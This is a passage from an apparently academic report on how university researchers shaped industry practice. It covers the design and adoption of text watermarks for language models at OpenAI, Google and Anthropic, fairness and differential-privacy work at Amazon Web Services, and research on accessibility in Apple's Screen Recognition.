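A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model gives every candidate a probability, and the software then draws one at random in line with those probabilities. Aaronson left the probabilities alone and replaced the random draw. Treating tokens as whole words, his method has four steps:

1. The model gives each candidate word a probability, *p*.
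2. A pseudorandom function combines the secret key, the last few words and the candidate, and returns a number *r* between 0 and 1. The numbers look random, but anyone with the key can calculate them again.
3. The software picks the candidate with the highest value of *r*^(1/*p*).
4. To test a text later, the detector recalculates *r* for each word in it and adds up the values of −ln(1 − *r*). A high total suggests that the model wrote the text.

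Suppose a model has written "The afternoon was cold and" and is choosing among three words. The numbers here are invented.

| Candidate | Probability *p* | Keyed number *r* | *r*^(1/*p*) | Detection score if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| wet | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 1.61 |
| windy | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The software picks "wet", although "grey" was more probable, because the key happened to give "wet" a high number. Because of the exponent, less probable words need higher numbers to be picked. To be picked instead of "wet" here, "grey" would have needed a number above 0.69 and "windy" one above 0.86.

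A person who writes "wet" in the same place does not know the key, so the keyed number could be anything from 0 to 1, and the detection score averages 1. When the watermarked model chooses among words with these three probabilities, the score averages about 1.78. One word is not enough to identify watermarked text, but over 100 such choices, a human text would score about 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and a watermarked text about 178. The detector does not need the prompt or the model's probabilities, because the keyed numbers depend only on the key and the text.

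Most texts give the model less freedom than this. If only ten of the 100 words offered such a choice and the other 90 were fully predictable, the watermarked text would score about 108, well within the normal range for human-written text. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* explains that a watermark "can only hide in freedom the model already has". Short passages, mathematics and some computer code are therefore hard to test.

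On average, the key leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged, so it does not push the model toward worse words. Picking the highest *r*^(1/*p*) is the same as picking the lowest −ln(*r*)/*p*, which behaves like the waiting time for a bus that comes at random. In the example, grey buses come every 2 minutes on average, wet ones every 3.3 minutes and windy ones every 5 minutes. Half of all the buses are grey, so the first to arrive is grey half the time, which matches the probability the model gave the word. The same holds for the other two words. The key favours "wet" in this sentence and will favour "grey" or "windy" in others.

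One drawback of the method is that the software always makes the same choice when the key and the preceding words are the same, so a user who asks a question twice may get the same answer twice. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, list this among the problems that later designs tried to solve. Each answer is, on average, as good as it would be without the watermark, but someone who wants ten different slogans could be worse off.

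Heavy rewriting or translation can also remove the pattern, which Aaronson considers the main technical weakness of such schemes. A theoretical result by Boaz Barak and colleagues suggests that, under plausible assumptions, no text watermark can be foolproof. Detecting a watermark is therefore much more informative than failing to detect one.

### Why OpenAI did not release it

In his August 2026 blog post *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, Aaronson says that Hendrik Kirchner of OpenAI built and tested the scheme. He had therefore influenced an internal tool soon after arriving, but getting it into the product was much harder. The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, which drew on a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that by August 2024 the watermark and a detector had been ready for about a year and the company was divided over releasing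 them. The internal debate lasted about two years.

One piece of evidence in that debate was a survey of ChatGPT users, nearly 30% of whom said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. People often don't do what they say they will in surveys, and these users would not have noticed any change in the text. But if even a tenth of that 30% left, the company would lose 3% of its users over a feature that mainly helps people who are not its customers, such as teachers. Because the question described a rival without a watermark, the survey could not show how users would react if every company had one.

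OpenAI gave other reasons in public. BTW Media's *OpenAI's text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* reports that the company worried that bad actors could get around the watermark and that it might disproportionately harm some groups, such as non-English speakers. A Portuguese-speaking researcher who used ChatGPT to write up real results in English would get the same watermark as a student who had ChatGPT invent the results. If journal editors or employers treated the watermark as evidence of cheating, they would harm the researcher unfairly.

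Aaronson says OpenAI's leaders worried mostly that customers would dislike watermarking and move to a competitor. He also says this was not their only worry, so the two accounts are compatible. Each side has some reason to favour its own version. A company looks better if it refuses out of concern for non-English speakers rather than revenue, and an inventor may prefer to think that a good idea lost for commercial reasons. The survey supports Aaronson because it shows that the company took the risk of losing users seriously enough to measure it.

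The concern about non-English speakers is also a real ethical objection, so OpenAI was not simply ignoring ethics when it refused. However, much of the harm depends on who can use the detector and what they do with the result. OpenAI could have released the watermark and restricted the detector, as Google did.

Aaronson also lost his main supporters when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had recruited him and led his team, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI split the team among other teams. He wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that he would spend his last months at the company "shepherding watermarking toward deployment". He was encouraged that interest in watermarking had grown inside OpenAI, at other companies and among legislators in the US and Europe. His leave was due to end that summer, and OpenAI still had not released the watermark.

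His university job probably made it easier for him to talk about this. He wrote in the same post that his main identity would always be as an academic, and that he never wanted to have to censor himself about his main research problems or sign a non-disparagement agreement. As far as he knew, he had not signed one. As a result, outsiders know much more about this decision than about most product decisions at AI companies. But OpenAI did not reverse the decision after he went back to Texas and described its reasons in public.

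### Google's watermark in Gemini

Google DeepMind's system, SynthID, marks images, audio and video as well as text. For text, it replaces Aaronson's selection rule with a knockout tournament. The software draws several candidate words according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word may enter more than once. It then pairs them off, and the word with the higher keyed number in each pair advances, with ties settled at random. Each round uses new keyed numbers, and the model outputs the winner of the final round.

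In the earlier example, the four entrants might be "grey", "wet", "grey" and "windy". "Wet" could beat the first "grey", the second "grey" could beat "windy", and "wet" could win the final. Likely words enter more often and the key doesn't favour any word on average, so "grey" still wins half of all tournaments. Because the entrants are chosen at random, the same question can also get different answers, which deals with the main drawback of Aaronson's method.

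Google DeepMind tested the watermark on part of Gemini's traffic and published the results in *Nature* in 2024. It compared how often users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to responses with and without the watermark, and found no statistically significant difference across nearly 20 million responses. In a separate controlled study, people who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

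This is strong evidence against the common objection that the watermark makes answers noticeably worse. It does not address OpenAI's fear, because users can be happy with an answer and still leave when they learn that a teacher or employer could identify where it came from.

Google reduced that risk by limiting who could use the detector. Aaronson calls its decision to deploy the watermark admirable, but says that people have to apply for the detection tool and that Google has been "stingy" with access. As a result, his colleagues got little help in dealing with students who cheat. A watermark that few people can check is unlikely to drive away many customers, which may partly explain why Google deployed one and OpenAI did not.

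Aaronson's influence on Google is less clear. He describes Google's method as extremely similar to his, and Anthropic places both in a family of methods that goes back to his 2022 proposal. But other researchers were also working on the problem. In 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a different watermark, which favours a secretly chosen part of the vocabulary at each step. Google would probably have found a usable method without Aaronson, but it might have been a different one.

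### Anthropic and the EU's law on marking text

Anthropic is adding a watermark to Claude's text "to comply with the EU AI Act", according to *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), published on 14 August. Its method is a version of Google's, and the company credits Aaronson with the original idea. He had given talks about his scheme at several places, including Anthropic.

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems "generating synthetic audio, image, video or text content", as quoted by the United Nations University (UNU), to mark their systems' output so that machines can detect it. The duty began on 2 August 2026, with an extension to 2 December for systems already on the market, according to Opper's *EU AI Act Article 50*. Marking must be effective and reliable as far as is technically feasible, given the state of the art. In July 2026, Anthropic and about 190 others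 also signed a code of practice on how to meet the duty.

The US law firm Barnes & Thornburg pointed out that Anthropic first disclosed the watermark in an update to its help pages instead of a product announcement. The firm took this as a sign that the watermark was a compliance measure and not a new feature, which agrees with what Anthropic says.

Anthropic nevertheless went further than EU law required by applying the watermark worldwide. It said it did not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region and would keep evaluating other approaches. This sounds more like technical convenience than principle, and Anthropic may later restrict the watermark to Europe. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models that supported the watermark, including several released before August.

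Aaronson was surprised and pleased, and thanked the EU. He expected that anyone could check a text for Claude's watermark. But in December the detector was still in a private preview for eligible organisations, such as regulators, journalists, independent researchers and educational organisations. Universities could apply for access, which was closer to what his colleagues had asked for. Anthropic said it planned to expand access.

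Some customers disliked the idea, as OpenAI had feared. Readers of Aaronson's post discussed an attack by John Gruber, a well-known Apple blogger, who called the watermark a perversion of writing and was offended that anything except his own needs should affect text written for him. Aaronson replied that Gruber had misunderstood the mathematics. Aaronson was right that the watermark need not lower the text's quality, but a customer can understand this and still object to carrying a mark for someone else's benefit. Complaints from bloggers don't show how many customers left, if any.

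### OpenAI's change of course

When Anthropic introduced text watermarks, OpenAI's watermarking still focused on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). OpenAI adopted a text watermark two months later. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), published on 5 October, presents the watermark as a response to the EU AI Act and describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

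*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would add the watermark to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks. Businesses anywhere that build on its models could turn the watermark on for some of those models. The company was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch".

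| Company | Text watermark | Where it applies by default | Who can check a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | In Gemini before the EU duty began | Gemini's text models | Applicants whom Google approves |
| Anthropic | From August 2026 | Worldwide | Eligible organisations, including educational ones |
| OpenAI | Announced in October 2026 | The EU | Researchers and expert organisations whom OpenAI approves |

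OpenAI replaced the 2022 prototype, in which the key decided each word, with a new method, textGrain, in which the key only shifts the probabilities. 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* ("AI's writing now carries a secret signal"), gives an example in which a model is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half of all keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the chance is still 50%, but a detector with the right key can look for the shift. OpenAI limits how much of the model's randomness the key may use up, so that repeated answers still vary.

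Preserving variety this way can make a watermark harder to detect after the text is edited. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that a detector could still find Aaronson's watermark in some edited texts where it could not find the one from the basic version of OpenAI's textGrain. They also constructed a toy scheme that preserves as much randomness and remains detectable in some cases where textGrain does not, so the weakness comes from textGrain's particular design.

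In OpenAI's own tests on psychology texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of passages of 200 tokens and 95% of passages of 400 tokens (roughly 300 words). The company set it to wrongly flag about 1% of texts without a watermark. Suppose a university checked 10,000 essays of 400 tokens each, 1,000 of them written by ChatGPT. The detector would correctly flag about 950 essays and wrongly flag about 90, so roughly one in 12 of the accused students would be innocent. OpenAI cited the risk of such errors when it kept the detector off the public web. This risk seems a sound reason for caution about the detector, but a weaker reason for leaving out the watermark altogether.

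Academics also helped to create the new method. Xiang Li, first author on OpenAI's technical report, was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Pennsylvania. The corresponding author, Weijie Su, now a researcher at OpenAI, had developed statistical tests for watermarks as a professor at the university's business school, according to Knowledge at Wharton. OpenAI therefore had academic expertise in watermarking both when it declined to release a watermark and when it adopted one.

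### Expertise, competition and law as causes

OpenAI employed Aaronson, the inventor, and had a working prototype, but it was the last of the three companies to adopt a text watermark, so expertise was clearly not enough. Anthropic adopted a scheme derived from his idea without employing him, after he had spread it through talks and conversation. The appointment may still have mattered, because he designed his scheme while at OpenAI and might not have thought about the problem in Texas. But the joint appointment did not get his idea into OpenAI's products, and it reached other companies' products through the open sharing that is normal in academia.

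A count of publications would miss this influence almost entirely. Aaronson never published a paper on the scheme because, by the time he sat down to write one, other researchers had already adopted his idea and moved beyond it. He appears in Anthropic's account only because the company chose to credit him.

The best evidence for law as a cause comes from a comparison within OpenAI. In October 2026 the company had one watermarking method and one set of products, but it planned to mark ChatGPT's text by default only where the law required it. Management and expertise cannot explain the difference, since they were the same in both places. OpenAI said that starting in one region would give it room to learn, which is reasonable, but it chose the region where marking was a legal duty.

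Aaronson had hoped that California would require all AI companies to watermark their output, but its lawmakers covered only audiovisual content and exempted text. OpenAI, which is based in California, did not make the text watermark a default for users there. It was more willing to mark images. By May 2026 it was using Google's SynthID on pictures from ChatGPT, and it also gave the public a tool to check them. OpenAI says it treats text differently because people can easily rewrite it. Users may also care less about a mark on a picture than on an essay with their name on it.

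In the model of company value described earlier, the law made a watermark worth more to the companies without changing how much they respected academic principles. Academic work may still have affected what the law could demand. A duty that depends on what is technically feasible would have meant little for text if nobody had shown how to mark it. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), a study by an independent expert, examines that feasibility and was completed about seven months before the duty began. A professor who cannot persuade one company may therefore still make it harder for any company to argue that regulators are asking for the impossible. Aaronson could plausibly have influenced the Act in this way, but no published record traces a link from his scheme to its text.

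The effect of competition is harder to separate from that of law. Aaronson saw a collective-action problem: each company might accept a watermark if its rivals had one, but none wanted to go first. The survey is consistent with this view, and a law that binds every company would solve the problem. But Google went first anyway. And if OpenAI had feared only losing customers to rivals without a watermark, it should have become more willing to mark text everywhere once Google and Anthropic did so, yet it limited the default to the EU. Perhaps it worried about smaller rivals or about models that people can run on their own computers, or perhaps it really did doubt the technology. Two months is also a short time to react to Anthropic's decision.

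Three companies are too few to rule out other explanations. They differ in their products, customers and managers, and any of these differences could explain Google's early start. Google may also have acted because it expected the EU's law, which legislators adopted in 2024, the year Google published its test. The three decisions were not independent, since Anthropic used Google's method and relied on Google's test with users. The technology had also improved by 2026, so OpenAI was reconsidering a somewhat different proposal from the one it had declined.

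If Anthropic finds a reliable way to limit its watermark by region and then removes it outside the EU, the law would explain nearly all of its decision to use one. If it instead keeps the watermark worldwide, something else must be contributing, such as a belief that readers everywhere should be able to find out where a text came from.

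## Fairness and privacy at Amazon Web Services: professors as part-time scholars

Aaronson went to OpenAI to work on the theory of AI safety and came up with the watermark along the way. Amazon took on Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth in 2020 specifically to work on fairness and privacy. Both are computer science professors at the University of Pennsylvania, and their 2019 book for general readers, *The Ethical Algorithm*, is about building such values into software. They joined Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and ready-made AI services to other companies. If professors bring academic principles into products anywhere, examples should be fairly easy to find here.

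Amazon also faced outside pressure. A 2019 audit found that its face-analysis software often mistook darker-skinned women for men, and in 2020 the company stopped police from using its face-matching software in criminal investigations. This allows a rough comparison between what two professors achieved inside the company and what critics achieved from outside.

### The Amazon Scholar programme

Amazon started the programme in 2019 and later reported hosting more than 250 scholars. According to Amazon, a scholar may advise business leaders on strategic plans or solve technical problems in a team's roadmap. Advice on strategy could affect what the company builds, whereas solving a problem in an existing roadmap helps with something the company has already chosen. Amazon does not list ethics among the fields for applicants, although its list is not exhaustive. Amazon Science's *Two Amazon Scholars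 elected to prestigious science organizations* (2021) reports that the Yale economist Dirk Bergemann, for example, joined to work on the grocery supply chain.

Kearns and Roth explained their reasons in a 2020 Amazon Science interview, *Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth discuss the ethics of machine learning*. Roth, who had mostly done theory, hoped to "have some effect on how consequential products actually work" and to find better problems for new theory. Kearns called himself a "long-term fan" of the company. People who admire a company may find it more willing to listen to them, but they may be slower to find fault with it.

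Only Kearns still seems to hold the post. On his university page, *Michael Kearns*, which lists his teaching for spring 2026, he describes himself as an Amazon Scholar since June 2020. Roth started in July 2020, according to his March 2025 CV, *Aaron L. Roth*. A speaker biography for a 2026 conference, Algorithmic Learning Theory's *Aaron Roth*, still lists him as an Amazon Scholar, but on his own page, *Aaron Roth*, which lists his teaching for autumn 2026, he describes the post as a previous one. He is now also a research scientist at Resolution, a nonprofit that works on aligning superintelligent AI. He does not explain on his page why he left Amazon.

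### Choosing a fairness measure

In the 2020 interview, Kearns criticised laws that try to prevent discrimination by forbidding lenders to use race as an input to their models. Leaving race out does not prevent discrimination and can make it worse. Kearns and Roth wanted regulators to look at the models' outputs instead.

One way to do this is to test for equal opportunity, a measure that Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro proposed in 2016. Their paper won an award in December 2026 for its lasting influence, as Srebro's institute, TTIC, reports. A model satisfies equal opportunity if, among the people who should get a positive result, it gives one to the same share of every group:

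P(positive result | should get one, group A) = P(positive result | should get one, group B)

Suppose 200 men and 200 women have a disease, and a diagnostic model detects it in 180 of the men (90%) and 150 of the women (75%). The model fails the test by 15 percentage points. To match the men's rate, it would have to detect the disease in 30 more women. The developers can calculate this gap only if they know each patient's sex.

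Many AWS services process data that doesn't record people's race or gender. In Amazon Science's *Responsible AI in the wild*, published in November 2023, Kearns and Roth give the example of speech recordings and explain that it may be a bad idea to guess a speaker's race from their voice. A speaker's accent is audible and bears more directly on whether the software understands them, so AWS compares its error rates across accents and dialects.

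This required a lot of data collection. AWS recorded representative speakers with different accents rather than professional actors, who would have been easier to find but speak too clearly. It varied the background noise and the phones, and carefully transcribed each word. It also asked some speakers for their race and gender so it could check those groups too.

The usual measure for speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said. If someone says "please call the clinic at nine" and the software writes "please call a clinic nine today", it makes one error of each kind in six words, a rate of 50%.

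A team still has to decide what counts as fair. In an invented example, 90% of users have accent A and 10% have accent B, and everyone says the same number of words.

| Version of the software | Error rate, accent A | Error rate, accent B | Gap | Error rate, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 6% | 14% | 8 points | 6.8% |
| Deliberately worse for A | 14% | 14% | 0 points | 14% |
| Trained on more speech with accent B | 6% | 9% | 3 points | 6.3% |

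A team that cared only about equal error rates would choose the second version, which helps nobody. Minimax fairness, which means minimising the error rate of the worst-off group, favours the third. Kearns and Roth published a paper on minimax group fairness with three colleagues in 2021. *Rekognition face matching*, AWS's guide to its face-matching software, describes a similar approach in which AWS looks for the groups on which the software performed least well and tries to improve its performance on them.

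This is probably the closest match between the scholars' research and AWS's stated practice. It is weak evidence that they influenced AWS, which might well have adopted the same rule without them, because no company wants to make a product worse for most of its customers. But the extra recordings in the example reduce the overall error rate by only half a percentage point, so a company that looked only at that rate might not pay for them. A fairness specialist could change that by getting the company to look at accent B separately.

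### Customers' settings and outside critics

AWS sells to businesses that build its services into their own products, so it cannot test every setting in which people will use them. Kearns and Roth give the example of a hospital where doctors dictate notes on their rounds. New imaging equipment on one floor might make a noise absent from AWS's recordings. This would increase transcription errors, perhaps more for some accents than for others, even though the software had passed its fairness tests.

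They recommend testing by the customer and collecting more data for such conditions. This makes sense because only the hospital knows about the noise, but it also moves some of the work from AWS, which employs fairness experts, to a hospital that probably has none.

Kearns and Roth also discuss what they call AI activism, in which scientists, journalists and nonprofits test a company's AI without its knowledge and publish the results. They consider it healthy but "somewhat adversarial", and mention that Amazon has received such publicity. They favour bias bounties, in which a company invites outsiders to look for groups that its model serves badly, much as software companies reward hackers for reporting security flaws. In one contest, different teams focused on different demographic features, which suggests that a crowd can find problems a single team would miss.

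They wrote a paper with Ira Globus-Harris in 2022 on a formal version of bias bounties. They describe recent proposals as partly "incubated at AWS", but do not name an AWS service that the company opened to a bias bounty. A bounty also lets the company choose which model outsiders may examine, and uninvited auditors are most useful for the models a company would prefer to keep from them.

Kearns and Roth write more about how Amazon changed their research than about how they changed Amazon. They expected to apply the definitions and algorithms they knew, but found that these were only one part of a long chain of data, models, customers and users. They say this altered their research agenda "in healthy ways". They also describe AWS's work on responsible AI as already under way when they arrived, and use "we" to mean the whole organisation, so a reader cannot tell which practices were their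 idea.

### AI Service Cards

On 30 November 2022, AWS (2022) introduced AI Service Cards, public documents that each describe an AI service's intended uses, limits and design choices. The first three covered face matching (Rekognition), reading identity documents (Textract AnalyzeID) and transcribing recordings in US English (Transcribe).

VentureBeat's *AWS AI Service Cards signal Amazon's responsible AI catch up* reports that Kearns spoke to Reuters about the launch. He said that Amazon had decided to issue the cards after auditing its software for privacy and fairness, and that they would address ethical concerns publicly as regulation approached. He evidently knew how the decision came about, but this does not establish that he proposed the cards or wrote any of them. Roth's part is even less clear.

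Amazon would quite possibly have published something similar to the cards without Kearns or Roth. Other companies already had comparable documents, and AWS said its customers were asking for transparency. Svetlana Sicular, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told VentureBeat that Amazon had fallen behind Microsoft and Google on responsible AI and was catching up. She counted the hiring of Kearns and Roth among its recent steps. Amazon's wish to catch up may therefore explain both the appointments and the cards.

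VentureBeat also quotes Krishnaram Kenthapadi, chief scientist at another AI company, praising the cards. Kenthapadi had co-written several papers with Kearns and Roth, including the one on minimax fairness, so his opinion was not entirely independent.

The face-matching card, which describes the release current in October 2024, contains the most detailed fairness result. iBeta, an accredited testing laboratory, tested the software on six groups defined by skin tone and gender. In the group with the lowest rate, the software recognised 99.97185% of genuine pairs (two photos of the same person) and missed about 28 in 100,000. This is an equal opportunity test, with genuine pairs in place of sick patients. No group can score above 100%, so the gap between any two groups was less than 0.03 percentage points.

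The other error is to match two different people. The worst rate in any group was about 1.2 per million comparisons. If every comparison had that error rate, a customer's search for one face among a million strangers would produce about one false match on average. AWS warns that large collections carry a higher risk but doesn't include this calculation.

iBeta's results also apply to favourable conditions. The photos were sharp and well lit, with nothing covering the face, and the software had to give a pair a similarity score above 95 out of 100 to count it as a match. AWS suggests that an app for sorting family photos might accept 80, which would let through more false matches. It does not name the group with the lowest rate or give the size of the dataset. It points out that results for groups vary from one dataset to another, so naming one group could mislead, but it could deal with this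 by publishing results for several datasets.

The transcription card has grown since 2022, and the version in AWS's *Amazon Transcribe*, current as of May 2026, covers more than 100 languages and regional variants. In it, AWS acknowledges that accuracy is highest for English, particularly US English, and that English gets the most extensive fairness testing. Speakers of less common languages therefore get a less accurate service and have less information about which speakers it fails.

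Outsiders have also tested Transcribe. Artificial Analysis' *Amazon Transcribe* reports a word error rate averaged over three datasets. Like the 6.8% in the example above, this average can hide a high error rate for a particular accent.

At the launch, Kearns said the most important thing was Amazon's commitment to issuing cards "on an ongoing basis and an expanded basis". Amazon has partly kept that commitment. The Transcribe card is recent and much broader, but AWS's *Amazon Textract AnalyzeID* still describes the release of 7 November 2022, perhaps only because the service has not changed.

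### Differential privacy in Clean Rooms

Clean Rooms is an AWS service that lets companies analyse their combined data without giving each other the raw records. In November 2023, AWS launched a version with differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal very little about any one person.

In the 2020 interview, Kearns used the example of a supermarket that publishes how many people are inside at 1 p.m. to explain the idea. If about 200 people are inside and the supermarket adds a random number between −25 and 25 to the count, the public learns roughly how busy it is but cannot work out whether a particular person was there.

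Noise with fixed limits can still reveal whether you were in the supermarket. Suppose a snoop knows that 200 other people were inside and wants to know whether you were too. If the noise never exceeds 25 people and the supermarket publishes 175, the true number cannot have been above 200, so you were not there. Systems with a strict guarantee therefore use noise that has no hard limit. Laplace noise is a standard kind. If it averages 25 people in either direction, your presence changes the probability of any published number by a factor of at most e^(1/25), or about 4%.

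The protection weakens as the supermarket publishes more counts. If it publishes 100 such counts and you could be in all of them, the factor can reach e^4, or about 55. The operator of such a service has to limit the number of questions or add more noise, which makes the answers less useful to paying customers.

Kearns and Roth were well qualified to help with this. Roth had co-written a standard textbook on differential privacy, and in 2021 and 2022 the two published papers with colleagues on answering many questions privately and on generating artificial data that protects the people in the original data. Kearns lists Amazon's announcement of the Clean Rooms feature among articles that he wrote, that quote him or that concern his work. This suggests that he had some part in the feature, but he does not specify what he did. The list omits Clean Rooms ML, a related feature for building models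 from combined data, so there is less reason to credit the scholars with that.

Amazon could also have adopted differential privacy without the professors, since the US Census Bureau was already using it for the 2020 census. No independent test of the Clean Rooms feature seems to be public. Outsiders could not easily check the privacy guarantee from the noisy answers alone, because it depends on the software adding the right amount of noise every time.

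### The 2019 audit and the halt on police use

Criticism of Rekognition began before Kearns and Roth joined Amazon. In June 2018, Amazon employees signed an open letter asking the company to stop selling Rekognition to the US immigration enforcement agency. Truthdig's *Amazon’s Facial Recognition Software Is Prone to Racial Profiling, Report Says* (2018) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union then tested the software with a database of 25,000 arrest records, and that the results added to concerns about racial profiling.

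In 2019, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini published an audit of how well commercial software identified gender from photos of faces. Amazon's Rekognition mistook darker-skinned women for men 31% of the time, compared with 1.5% for Microsoft's software, according to ITPro's *MIT research finds ethnic and gender bias in Amazon Rekognition*.

AWS disputed the result, saying that the researchers had used an outdated version, which it had since improved, and that its own extensive tests did not show such poor performance. An improvement may well have reduced the errors, but it would not invalidate the audit's findings about the version Raji and Buolamwini tested.

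AWS also objected that Raji and Buolamwini had tested facial analysis, which estimates attributes such as gender, not facial recognition, which matches faces to identify people. This is a fair distinction, and an error rate of 31% on gender does not mean that the software would misidentify 31% of suspects. But for the same reason, iBeta's good results for face matching do not show that Amazon fixed the problem Raji and Buolamwini found.

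Amazon halted police use of its face matching in June 2020, after a police officer murdered George Floyd. It extended the halt indefinitely in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon rolling out AI service cards for transparency on facial recognition limitations*. The halt was still in place in the October 2024 service card, which refers customers to section 50.9 of AWS's service terms. The halt applies to police use of face matching in criminal investigations, and the card does not extend it to the gender estimates that Raji and Buolamwini tested.

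Amazon disputed the audit and went on allowing police use for more than a year, so the audit alone did not cause the halt. The protests after Floyd's murder were probably the immediate cause. But without the earlier tests and the employees' letter, the public might not have connected protests against police violence with a cloud company's software.

Kearns joined Amazon in the month of the halt and Roth a month later, so they are very unlikely to have caused it. The criticism more plausibly contributed to their appointments, since bad publicity about bias is an obvious reason to hire two experts on fairness. Both were there when Amazon extended the halt in 2021, but no public evidence connects them to that decision.

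The halt also went further than the cards, which describe risks but leave the choice to customers. It banned one use by the police, presumably at some cost in sales. But the scholars may have prevented harms that never became public, for example by persuading a team to collect more speech with a neglected accent. Such work could matter more to ordinary users than the ban.

Most of the evidence about the two men comes from Amazon, or from the men themselves while Amazon was paying them. It establishes what they worked on and what AWS tells its customers. But an influential scholar and one whom the product teams ignored could leave much the same public record, consisting of a title, an essay on the company's website and a few quotations in the press. Roth no longer works at Amazon and may be freer to describe any advice it turned down, unless he signed an agreement that prevents it.

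## Human-centred design: accessibility at Apple and design guidance at Google

In 2019, Patel and colleagues hoped that academics would bring human-centred approaches to companies, as well as ethics. By then, university research in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, had been reaching companies for decades. Many HCI researchers build working prototypes, so counting patents can measure part of the field's influence.

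Two cases show how people with university posts might influence design at AI companies. Jeffrey Bigham, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also leads research at Apple, worked on an iPhone feature for blind people. Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, now professors at Harvard, founded the Google group that wrote a handbook on designing AI products.

### How often patents cite HCI research

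In *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that US patents had cited 20.1% of 23,432 papers published at four leading HCI conferences between 1980 and 2018. The same method gave 25% for computer vision, 11% for language processing and 5% for two large AI conferences. At UIST, a conference on new interface technology, the share was between 60% and 80% for papers from 1990 to 2010. By contrast, Ahmed and colleagues found that company patents rarely cite responsible AI research.

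The HCI papers that patents cited were 10.5 years old on average, and this lag has grown since the 1990s. The paper with the most patent citations (708) appeared in 1985 and described a tablet that could sense several fingers at once. Multi-touch took another 22 years to become a product.

In 2018, patents whose inventors cited their own papers came an average of less than 6.3 years after those papers, compared with more than 14 years when inventors cited other people's work. Microsoft and Xerox accounted for 46% of these self-citations and academics rarely made them, so the shorter gap mostly reflects company researchers patenting their company's own work. It therefore gives only limited support to the case for joint appointments, in which a professor inside a company does not have to wait for the company to discover the research.

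A patent citation is also weak evidence that anyone used the research. Inventors have to disclose related earlier work, including work they cite only to show that their invention is different, and patent examiners add more references. Only 4.1% of the papers appeared in the main text of a patent, where inventors are more likely to mention what they relied on. Many patents never lead to a product.

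The count also misses a lot of influence. A designer who watches users struggle with a prototype and then simplifies it has used a method from HCI but probably not invented anything patentable. Cao and colleagues found that patents were more likely to cite papers on new systems than papers on theory or on social and experience design. A patent count would therefore tend to miss the influence of a professor whose main contribution was to persuade a company to listen to its users.

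### How Screen Recognition works

Blind people can use a phone with a screen reader, which speaks the contents of the screen as they swipe from one element to the next. Apple's screen reader, VoiceOver, depends on descriptions that each app's developer writes in code, for instance that a paper plane icon is a button called "Send". If the developer leaves a description out, VoiceOver may announce the button without a name or skip it. *Screen Recognition* (Zhang, de Greef and colleagues, 2021) describes a way for the phone to work out the missing descriptions from the image on the screen.

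To collect examples, the researchers had ten workers go through popular free iPhone apps by hand and capture their screens. Forty workers then drew a box around each visible element and recorded what it was. The final dataset had 77,637 screens from 4,068 apps. When the researchers compared the boxes with the developers' descriptions, 59% of screens had at least one element that seemed to be missing for VoiceOver users, and 94% of apps had at least one such screen.

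They used the data to train an object detector, a model that draws a box around each element in a screenshot and assigns it to one of 13 types, such as text, slider or ticked checkbox. Their first design needed more than a second per screen and over 120 megabytes of memory, which was too much for a phone. The final design takes about 10 milliseconds on an iPhone 11 and uses 20 megabytes.

The model's average precision, a measure that rewards finding most of the elements without reporting ones that aren't there, was 71.3%. It ranged from 27% for ticked checkboxes, which the model often misclassified as icons, to 92% for switches in the "off" position. A detection counted as correct only if the model's box and the true box shared more than half of their combined area.

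That standard is stricter than a blind user needs. Suppose a button is 100 pixels wide and the model draws a box of the right size 40 pixels too far to the right. The box and the button overlap for 60 pixels and together span 140, so the overlap is only 43% of their combined area and the detection counts as a miss. But VoiceOver taps the centre of the box, which is still on the button, so the user can press it. When Zhang and colleagues counted detections whose centre fell on the right element, the average rose to 75.4%.

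An app could still be unpleasant to use after the software had found its elements. Three blind engineers who test software at Apple and two senior accessibility engineers tried new versions for five months and helped design improvements. One improvement grouped related elements, such as a picture and its caption, which cut the average number of items on a screen from about 22 to 12. Screen reader users also preferred the software to call an icon a button only when its confidence was high, because a false "button" that does nothing is confusing, while they may try a real button even if the software fails to identify it.

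This is human-centred design in a fairly full sense. Blind people worked on the feature directly, whereas the 2026 review of industry practice found that companies mostly involve users late and through intermediaries. But these blind contributors were Apple employees and probably knew more about VoiceOver than most of its users.

### The user study and the release

Nine other people with visual impairments, four Apple test engineers and five outside volunteers, then compared VoiceOver with and without Screen Recognition. Zhang and colleagues asked each person to choose three apps that were hard to use and to spend ten minutes on each app in both modes. The average rating rose from 2.08 to 3.73 with Screen Recognition, on a scale from 1 (unusable) to 5 (completely usable). One of the Apple engineers got a high score in a game and called it "the first mainstream game I've ever been able to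 play on iOS", apart from a quiz app.

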